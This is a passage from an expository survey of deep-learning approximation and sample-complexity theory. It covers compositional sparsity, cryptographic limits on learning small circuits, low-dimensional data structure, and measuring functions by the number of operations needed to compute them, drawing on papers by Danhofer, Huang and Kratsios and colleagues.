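For functions of real numbers, however, their definition is too broad. It limits the number of parts and the inputs of each part but does not require the parts to be smooth. Kolmogorov's formula builds every continuous function of ten variables from 231 univariate functions and additions of two numbers, so every such function meets the definition. Stone's limit shows that not all of these functions are easy to learn, so having few inputs per part is not enough. The reduction to 8,000 samples also depends on the parts being smooth.

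Computability also does not guarantee that a target is learnable. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 result by Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali about one-way functions. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography relies on them. If they exist, then some families of small circuits produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict from examples. These circuits are compositionally sparse, and networks of moderate size can compute them, but no efficient algorithm can recover their parts from examples alone.

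Danhofer and colleagues accept this and look for conditions that make learning easier. Examples of the intermediate results help because a learner can then learn each part separately. Connecting each unit to only a few inputs, as in the networks used for images, also helps. They leave open whether gradient descent can find the parts without such help.

*Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (Huang, Rosasco and Fiorito, 2026) bounds the error of deep networks that learn compositional functions from samples, when the size of the weights is limited. The rates avoid the curse of dimensionality.

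Other kinds of structure also reduce the effective number of variables. The target may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, or the inputs may lie close to a surface of low dimension. For example, if the ten controls always move together in two patterns, the factory's data lie on a two-dimensional surface, and the count for d = 2 applies. Danhofer and colleagues doubt that real data always meet the conditions this second explanation needs. They also note that proofs about learning weighted sums mostly concern shallow networks and simplified training. Seemingly harmless assumptions, such as never using a sample twice, can change the number of samples required.

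*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring a target function by the number of elementary operations needed to compute it. The function √x and a typical path of Brownian motion, the random jitter of a particle in a liquid, are about equally smooth, with a Hölder exponent of about 1/2. Standard theory, which uses only smoothness, therefore assigns both about ε^(−2) units, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Counting operations gives about ε^(−1), or 100, for the square root.

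The difference is much larger for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a road network. The answer changes by no more than the road lengths do, so in standard theory it counts as a general Lipschitz function. For k points, the predicted network size is ε^(−ck²), where c is a positive constant. But a known algorithm solves the problem with additions and comparisons, and the number of weights in a network that copies its steps grows only like log(1/ε).

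Kratsios and colleagues also prove that a very broad class of architectures is universal whenever it includes even one operation that is not a weighted sum plus a constant. They conclude that "approximation power is a baseline rather than a differentiator", and that comparisons between architectures should look at properties such as stability, symmetry and how well training works. Their small networks, however, come from known algorithms. Finding the shortest-route network from samples would still require discovering the algorithm or something equally good.
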